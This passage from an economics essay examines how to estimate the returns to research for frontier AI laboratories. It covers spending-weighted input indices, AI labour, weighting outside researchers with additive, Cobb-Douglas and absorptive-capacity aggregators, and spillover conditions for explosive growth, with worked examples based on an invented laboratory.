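Cunningham and colleagues generalise the OpenAI calculation. They divide a laboratory's research input into human researchers, computation for experiments, and inference computation, which runs the AI systems that help with research. The growth of the total is

g_R = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K

S is each input's share of research spending, and L, E and K stand for the three inputs in that order. The reasoning is that a laboratory trying to keep its costs down will buy each input until the last dollar spent on it brings as much progress as a dollar spent on the others. An input's share of spending then equals its elasticity.

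An analyst who knows only total spending can estimate the growth in real research inputs by subtracting the growth in input prices from the growth in spending. This requires a price index specific to AI research, because the price of computation falls rapidly while wages do not. No such index is available, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories build their own.

Their calibration has staff and experimental computation each tripling every year, so research input also triples, whatever their shares. Software efficiency triples too, which gives an r of exactly 1. But estimates of staff growth range from twofold to threefold a year, and the computation figure is based on the world's total stock of AI chips, which grew about 3.3-fold. Estimates of efficiency growth that include gains after pre-training range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. At tenfold, with the same inputs, r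 would be 2.1.

The index covers only what the laboratory pays for. It includes the hours employees spend reading a university paper and the computation they use to test its method, but not the work that went into the paper, into open-source software, or into rivals' published results.

The argument about costs does not justify giving free research zero weight. We can infer how much the laboratory values chips from its spending on them, because it chooses how many to buy. We can't infer the value of university papers from its budget, because it neither pays for them nor decides how many are written. If these free inputs matter and grew more slowly than the paid ones, true research input grew less than threefold, and r is above 1 on Cunningham and colleagues' own figures.

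### AI systems as uncounted researchers

Headcount was a reasonable measure of research labour when people did nearly all the work, but at the laboratories they no longer do. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

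As an illustration, if these last two figures measured shares of all research effort, humans would have supplied 99 per cent of it in March and 74 per cent in August. Total effort per employee would then have risen 1.34-fold in five months, or 0.70 log points a year. Adding staff growth of 0.85 gives total effort growth of 1.55. If software efficiency still grew at 1.1, r would fall from 1.29 to 0.71.

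The true effect is probably smaller. AI systems likely took over the easier tasks first, and software progress may also have sped up. The figures come from a list of 378 kinds of task, which Anthropic weighted by the staff time spent on each. Tadepalli notes that the company has published only the overall shares, so outsiders can't check how much the automated tasks contribute to progress.

Other measures of the change vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a roughly eightfold rise between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 in the code each Anthropic engineer merged per day. Technical workers surveyed by the evaluation organisation METR thought AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's researchers put the gain at about fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

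The spend-weighted index is meant to account for AI labour through inference computation, but Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on what laboratories spend on it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. If that share reached 10 per cent of research spending, it added about 0.10 log points to research input in those six months, or 0.20 a year, and r would fall from 1 to about 0.85. If it reached only 1 per cent, the effect would be negligible.

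Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out of their calibration, partly because the efficiency estimate they use dates from 2024, before AI did much of the research. That keeps the two sides of the calculation consistent, but the resulting r applies to a way of doing research that the laboratories are abandoning.

Counting computation also misses improvements in the models that run on it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest adjusting for this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The estimates they cite imply that each additional point lets the same amount of inference computation do 16 to 35 per cent more work. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, so the same computation would do between 11 and 120 times as much work. Cunningham and colleagues caution that the adjustment is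 out of date and combines two studies of different tasks and models.

Headcount also understates the growth of outsiders' effort, because university researchers and independent programmers can use many of the same AI systems as insiders. If AI increased everyone's output by the same factor, insiders and outsiders would keep their shares of the total, and both series would need the same correction. Laboratories have probably gained more, since they have unreleased models and much more computation.

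Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and benefits from outside research as much as it would from 500 more. AI then triples the output of the laboratory's researchers and doubles that of the outsiders. Research input rises from 1,500 to 4,000 researcher-equivalents and the outsiders' share falls from 33 to 25 per cent, but a headcount would show neither change because nobody was hired.

None of the series in the table measures how much AI labour outsiders use. When a university group pays for a laboratory's model and uses it to develop a better training method, the laboratory records the payment as revenue, so the computation is missing from its research budget even if it later adopts the method. Paper counts could instead overstate what outsiders contribute, because AI tools that make papers quicker to write can raise the number of papers without giving laboratories more ideas to use.

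## What different weights do to the estimate

Nobody appears to have published a spillover-weighted research series for a frontier laboratory, so the calculations below use an invented laboratory to illustrate how different weights change the estimate.

Suppose a laboratory has L = 1,000 researchers and their number grows at 0.85 log points a year, about the rate reported for OpenAI's staff. Another N = 100,000 researchers work outside it, and their number grows at 0.20, close to the figure for technical staff across the AI sector. Software efficiency grows at 1.1. Counting only the insiders gives an r (the returns to research) of 1.1/0.85, or 1.29. Counting the outsiders too requires an aggregator, a formula that combines inside researchers, outside researchers and computation into one measure of research input.

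### Adding outsiders at a discount

The simplest aggregator adds the two groups:

R = L + ωN

The spillover weight ω (omega) is the number of insiders that one outsider is worth. With ω at 0.01, the outsiders are worth 1,000 insiders and make up half of the total. Research input then grows at the average of 0.85 and 0.20, which is 0.525, and r is 1.1/0.525, or 2.10.

| ω | Outsiders' share of input | Growth of input | r |
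|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.850 | 1.29 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 0.525 | 2.10 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.259 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 99% | 0.206 | 5.33 |

Even a small weight on outsiders has a large effect on the estimate, because there are 100 outsiders for every insider. An analyst who counts each outsider as a tenth of an insider gets an estimate much closer to the one from counting everyone equally than to the one from counting only insiders.

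These values of r hold only at one moment, because the faster-growing group keeps gaining share. With ω at 0.01, insiders make up 50 per cent of research input today, up from 12 per cent three years ago, and will make up 88 per cent three years from now. Input grew at an average of 0.39 a year over the past three years, which gives an r of 2.84. Over the next three years it will grow at an average of 0.66, which gives an r of 1.66 if software progress stays at 1.1. Because r changes even when the weight is fixed, an analyst should average input growth over exactly the period that the efficiency data cover.

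The drift also conflicts with the assumption of steady growth. If research input accelerated while software efficiency grew at a constant rate, no single r fits the whole period.

### Multiplying instead of adding

The Cobb-Douglas function, which economists commonly use to combine labour and capital, avoids the drift:

R = L^(1−b) N^b

The exponent b is the elasticity of research input with respect to outsiders. If b is 0.3, one per cent more outsiders raises research input by 0.3 per cent, however many outsiders there are. At that value, input grows at 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.655, and r is 1.68.

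If AI systems take over the laboratory's research while the number of outsiders stays fixed, doubling the laboratory's workforce raises research input only 1.62-fold (2 to the power 0.7). The return to expanding the laboratory alone, (1−b)r, therefore replaces r as the number to compare with 1. It equals 0.7 × 1.68, or 1.18.

That is below the 1.29 from counting only insiders, even though r itself went up. The insiders-only estimate gives the laboratory credit for all of the progress, including the part that came from growth in outside research. Writing out (1−b)r in full gives

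return to expanding the laboratory alone = g_A / (g_L + b g_N/(1−b))

If the number of outsiders was growing, the second term in the denominator is positive, so the result is lower than g_A/g_L. With the growth rates used here, the result falls below 1 once b exceeds 0.56.

The evidence from listed firms does not rule out such a high value. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen's results imply that the elasticity for outside research was about four times that for a firm's own research. If the same ratio held for the laboratory, b would be 0.8, r would be 3.33, and the return to expanding the laboratory alone would be 0.67.

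Progress could still be fast with a return below 1. With b at 0.8 and the number of outsiders still growing at 0.20, an automated laboratory would settle at software growth of 1.6 log points a year, compared with 1.1 before. If the number of outsiders stopped growing, progress would gradually slow.

### Outsiders whose work has to be absorbed

Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity implies that the weight on outsiders should rise with the laboratory's own research. A simple version is

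R = L + γωN, with γ = L/(L + 1,000)

With ω at 0.05, the outsiders' work would be worth that of 5,000 insiders if the laboratory could use all of it. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers has a γ of 0.5, so it absorbs the equivalent of 2,500 insiders, and its total research input is 3,500.

The absorbed part grows for two reasons. The number of outsiders rises at 0.20 a year, and γ rises as the laboratory hires. At this size, one per cent more insiders raises γ by 1,000/(L + 1,000), or 0.5 per cent, so the absorbed part grows at 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.20 = 0.625. The whole input then grows at

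(1,000 × 0.85 + 2,500 × 0.625)/3,500 ≈ 0.689

and r is about 1.60. An analyst who treated γ as a constant 0.5 would have the absorbed part growing at only 0.20 and would get an r of 2.85.

The return to expanding the laboratory alone is r times the elasticity of research input with respect to insiders. One per cent more insiders adds 10 units of their own research and 12.5 units of absorbed research to a total of 3,500, so the elasticity is 0.643. The return is therefore 0.643 × 1.60, or about 1.03.

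As the laboratory grows, γ approaches 1. It is 0.9 with 9,000 researchers and 0.99 with 99,000. More hiring then barely changes what the laboratory can absorb, so the formula approaches the additive one, L + 5,000. The fixed 5,000 becomes a small part of the total, so the elasticity approaches 1 and the return to expanding the laboratory approaches the full 1.60.

If r stays at 1.60, the return first falls to 0.93 at about 2,400 researchers, then climbs back above 1 at about 5,250 and reaches 1.14 at 10,000. In the middle of that range, the laboratory has absorbed most of what outsiders offer, but its own research is not yet large enough to make up for getting nothing new from them. An automated laboratory could therefore speed up, slow down and speed up again without any change in how hard ideas are to find.

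### Whether insiders can replace outsiders

The next table compares the aggregators. The last column gives the return when the laboratory's automated workforce is far larger than the outside pool.

| Aggregator | Measured r | Laboratory alone, at first | Laboratory alone, in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders only | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Additive, ω = 0.01 | 2.10 | 1.05 | 2.10 |
| Additive, ω = 0.1 | 4.25 | 0.39 | 4.25 |
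| Cobb-Douglas, b = 0.3 | 1.68 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Absorptive capacity, ω = 0.05 | 1.60 | 1.03 | 1.60 |

Every method of counting outsiders raises r and lowers the initial return to expanding the laboratory alone. The later return depends on whether insiders can replace outsiders. In the additive formula, enough insiders can replace them fully. With ω at 0.1, the return exceeds 1 once the laboratory's workforce passes about 3,100, and it keeps rising after that. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, insiders can only partly make up for a fixed outside pool, no matter how many the laboratory adds.

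A more general formula includes both cases:

R = (0.7L^p + 0.3N^p)^(1/p)

L and N are multiples of their starting values, so both begin at 1. Setting p to 1 gives an additive formula, and letting p approach 0 gives the Cobb-Douglas one. With p below 0, the two groups need each other, so a shortage of either limits total research input. At the start, research input grows at a rate of 0.655 for every value of p, so the measured r is 1.68 in each case. But once the laboratory's workforce has grown tenfold with the outside pool fixed, the return to expanding it further is 1.61 if p is 1, 1.18 if p is near 0, and only 0.32 if p is −1.

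Past growth rates therefore can't settle the matter on their own. An analyst needs evidence from cases where one group changed and the other did not. The scientists who lost access to foreign research in 1914 did not make up for it with their own work, which suggests that outside research is hard to replace. But they did not have a workforce that could grow a hundredfold. AI systems might also be able to redo outsiders' research, though thousands of copies of one model may well try similar ideas and miss the same ones.

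### How fast outside research has grown

The assumed growth rate of 0.20 for outsiders also needs checking. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) identifies individual computer science authors on arXiv, a public archive of preprints. Its figures add up to 155,620 active authors in 2021 and 308,583 in 2025, a growth rate of 0.17 log points a year. From 2010–2012 to 2023–2025, the number of authors grew about 0.09 a year faster in AI-related fields than in computer science as a whole. If the gap was the same after 2021, the number of AI authors grew by roughly 0.26 a year.

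Much of this growth comes from people who publish little. Two-thirds of the 2025 authors first posted a computer science paper there after 2021. When Li and colleagues divided each paper equally among its authors, these newcomers averaged a third of a paper each, compared with almost one for authors active in both years. Weighting authors by output gives the same growth rate, 0.17 a year, because authors active in both years increased their output by 41 per cent.

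About three-quarters of the authors who first appeared in the archive between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. They add to the pool a laboratory can draw on if they moved into machine learning from another field, such as engineering, but not if they were already computer scientists and only started posting preprints. The count also includes the laboratories' own authors, whom an analyst would have to remove.

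Other measures give quite different rates. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) lists 859 papers at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021 and 2,261 in 2024, which is growth of 0.32 a year. Papers at NeurIPS, another leading conference, grew at 0.21 a year between 2019 and 2022. Conference organisers decide how many papers to accept, so these figures partly reflect their choices. AI publications of all kinds grew more slowly, at 0.08 a year between 2013 and 2024 and by only 6.3 per cent in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Uploads of models to the sharing site Hugging Face grew faster, at 0.55 a year or more, and more than tripled between 2023 and 2025, although many are probably small variations on existing models.

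| Outside measure | Growth | r, additive (ω = 0.1) | r, Cobb-Douglas | r, absorptive | Laboratory alone, Cobb-Douglas | Laboratory alone, absorptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI publications | 0.08 | 7.33 | 1.78 | 1.82 | 1.24 | 1.17 |
| Computer science authors | 0.17 | 4.75 | 1.70 | 1.65 | 1.19 | 1.06 |
| Assumed above | 0.20 | 4.25 | 1.68 | 1.60 | 1.18 | 1.03 |
| AI authors, if the gap persisted | 0.26 | 3.51 | 1.63 | 1.50 | 1.14 | 0.97 |
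| ICLR papers | 0.32 | 2.99 | 1.59 | 1.42 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| Hugging Face uploads | 0.55 | 1.91 | 1.45 | 1.17 | 1.01 | 0.75 |

The additive estimate is the most sensitive to the weight on outsiders, because they make up 91 per cent of its total. The Cobb-Douglas estimate changes little, since outsiders have an elasticity of only 0.3. In the absorptive version, the return to expanding the laboratory alone drops below 1 once the number of outsiders grows faster than about 0.23 a year. That threshold is between the measured growth rate for computer science authors and the rough figure for AI authors.

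### Adding computation

All of these calculations leave out computers. In the published calculation for OpenAI, computation has an elasticity of 0.67 and grows at 1.3 log points a year. With inside researchers only, r is 0.96. Replacing their growth rate of 0.85 with the 0.655 from the Cobb-Douglas mix of insiders and outsiders gives

g_R = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.655 ≈ 1.09

and r rises only to 1.01. Researchers account for just a third of research input here, so changing which researchers to count has a limited effect.

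This formula includes only the laboratory's computers, but outsiders use computers too. If outside computation also had an elasticity share of 0.3 and grew at 0.5 a year, total research input would grow at 0.93 and r would be 1.19. Leaving out the outsiders' computers would then matter about three times as much as leaving out the outsiders themselves. The 0.5 is a guess, because nobody has a good data series for computation used in outside research. The 3.3-fold yearly growth in the world's stock of AI chips can't be used instead, because that stock includes the frontier laboratories' chips and those that serve customers.

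Computation also limits what automation can do. If the laboratory's workforce grows while its computers and the outside pool stay fixed, the return is 0.33 × 0.7 × 1.01, or about 0.23. More efficient software could raise this by reducing the computation each experiment needs. The figure assumes a Cobb-Douglas relationship between researchers and computers. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how easily one can replace the other was inconclusive.

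Their own calibration shows how the wrong return can distort a forecast. They ask how much research effort must rise with each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index for progress to accelerate without growth in other inputs. This happens if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the return to research, the proportional rise in research effort per point, and the response of capabilities to software efficiency. They set the return to research at 1 and the response of capabilities at 6.5, so effort must rise by about 15 per cent per point. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that it has actually risen by about 9 per cent per point, though they think this figure is increasing.

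Adding outsiders to this calculation, with b at 0.3 and growth of 0.20, raises r from 1 to 1.33. If only the laboratory's effort rises with AI capabilities, the right number is 0.7 × 1.33, or 0.93, and the threshold rises from 15 to 17 per cent. The full 1.33 would apply, lowering the threshold to 12 per cent, only if AI raised outsiders' research effort by the same proportion.

### Research sectors that help each other

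A laboratory's progress affects outside research, for example when a university group uses the laboratory's model to write code, but the aggregators treat the outside pool as fixed or growing at its own pace. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of feedback between research sectors as an innovation network, in which research and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive.

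For two sectors, software (S) and hardware (H), growth becomes explosive if

β_S β_H < φ_S φ_H

The two β terms measure how quickly ideas get harder to find within each sector, as in the Jones equation. The two φ (phi) terms measure the spillovers between the sectors. To see where the condition comes from, suppose both β terms are 0.8 and software improves by one per cent. If the spillover to hardware research is 0.6, hardware can become 0.6/0.8, or 0.75 per cent, better before the growing difficulty of finding ideas offsets the spillover. If the spillover back is 0.9, the better hardware then supports a further software improvement of 0.9 × 0.75/0.8, or 0.84 per cent. This is less than the original one per cent, so the feedback fades. With spillovers of 0.9 in both directions, the further improvement would be 1.27 per cent and growth would accelerate.

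With more than two sectors, the analyst puts all the effects into a matrix and checks whether its largest eigenvalue exceeds 1, which is the same test of whether an improvement comes back larger after passing through the network. The full model also has an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, growth became infinite within six years when AI fully automated software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The result held even with bottlenecks, as long as automation spread to new tasks fast enough.

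The model's sectors are fields of technology, not organisations. Applying it to a laboratory and the researchers outside it extends the model, and nobody has estimated the spillovers this would need. The extension is still useful because it includes the laboratory's effect on outsiders. Suppose that inside the laboratory λ (the effect of adding researchers) is 1 and β is 1.2, so r is 0.83 and automating the laboratory would not be enough for acceleration. Once AI does the research, the growing AI workforce offsets most of the increasing difficulty, and the laboratory's β term shrinks to 1.2 − 1, or 0.2.

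Suppose β is 0.8 for the outsiders, the spillover from them to the laboratory is 0.3, and the spillover from the laboratory to them is 0.6. The product of the spillovers, 0.18, exceeds the product of the β terms, 0.16, so growth accelerates. If the laboratory halved its spillover to outsiders by publishing less and restricting its models, the product of the spillovers would fall to 0.09 and growth would not accelerate. Such secrecy might protect the laboratory's lead while slowing its own progress.

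The model also implies that an estimate of r will be too high if it ignores spillovers from a growing outside sector. In the laboratory's case, an insiders-only calculation with λ at 1 gives a β of 0.85/1.1, or 0.77, and an r of 1.29. Suppose outside knowledge grew at 0.5 a year and had a spillover of 0.3, so that it contributed 0.15 to the laboratory's progress. The true β is then (0.85 + 0.15)/1.1, or 0.91, and r is 1.10. The insiders-only calculation makes ideas look easier to find than they were because it leaves out the help from outside. In the Cobb-Douglas case, counting outsiders also lowered the return to expanding the laboratory alone, from 1.29 to 1.18.

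### Building and reporting a weighted series

An analyst with access to reasonable data could put a weighted series together as follows.

1. Choose the measure of progress first, then the organisations and years that match it. If the measure tracks the best efficiency achieved anywhere, the insiders should be the staff of all the laboratories that competed for it.

2. Count the people who do research inside, year by year, and keep their computation separate. Total headcount is a poor substitute. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish staff numbers split by seniority and between researchers and engineers, which would also show whether the mix has changed. AI systems that do research need their own line, based on the computation they use.

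3. Count outsiders in several groups, such as universities, other frontier laboratories and independent programmers. Match names across papers and employers so that nobody appears both inside and outside in the same year. When using papers, divide each one among its authors, since teams have grown. Li and colleagues found that the average computer science paper had 2.6 authors in 2010–2012 and 4.8 in 2023–2025, so counting a paper once for every author would make output appear to grow too fast.

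4. Give each group a weight for each year, based on similarity of research or on citations per paper, and lag the outside research by a year or two. Then check that randomly shuffled weights explain the record of progress less well.

5. Set the overall value of outside research from evidence about outcomes. Tracing the methods in finished models and measuring what each one saves is one source. Another is to ask the people who run research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or twice of both. The same survey could ask how much progress they would lose if they could not read any outside work from the past two years, and whether doubling their own staff would make up for it. The last question bears directly on whether insiders can replace outsiders.

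6. Calculate r with at least an additive and a Cobb-Douglas aggregator, using average growth over the period. Alongside it, calculate the return to expanding only the group that AI would automate. Someone forecasting the automation of one laboratory needs the second number, while someone forecasting automation across the whole field needs r.

7. Publish the growth rate and share of each group at the start and end of the period, the result with outsiders left out, and the range across plausible weights. Readers who disagree with a weight can then redo the calculation.

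For the invented laboratory without computation, a fair report would use ranges of 0.17 to 0.32 for outsiders' growth and 0.1 to 0.5 for b. The Cobb-Douglas r then lies between 1.38 and 2.16, and the return to expanding the laboratory alone lies between 0.94 and 1.27. Raising b increases r but lowers the return to expanding the laboratory alone, so reporting only r would make heavier reliance on outsiders look like a stronger case for acceleration inside the laboratory.
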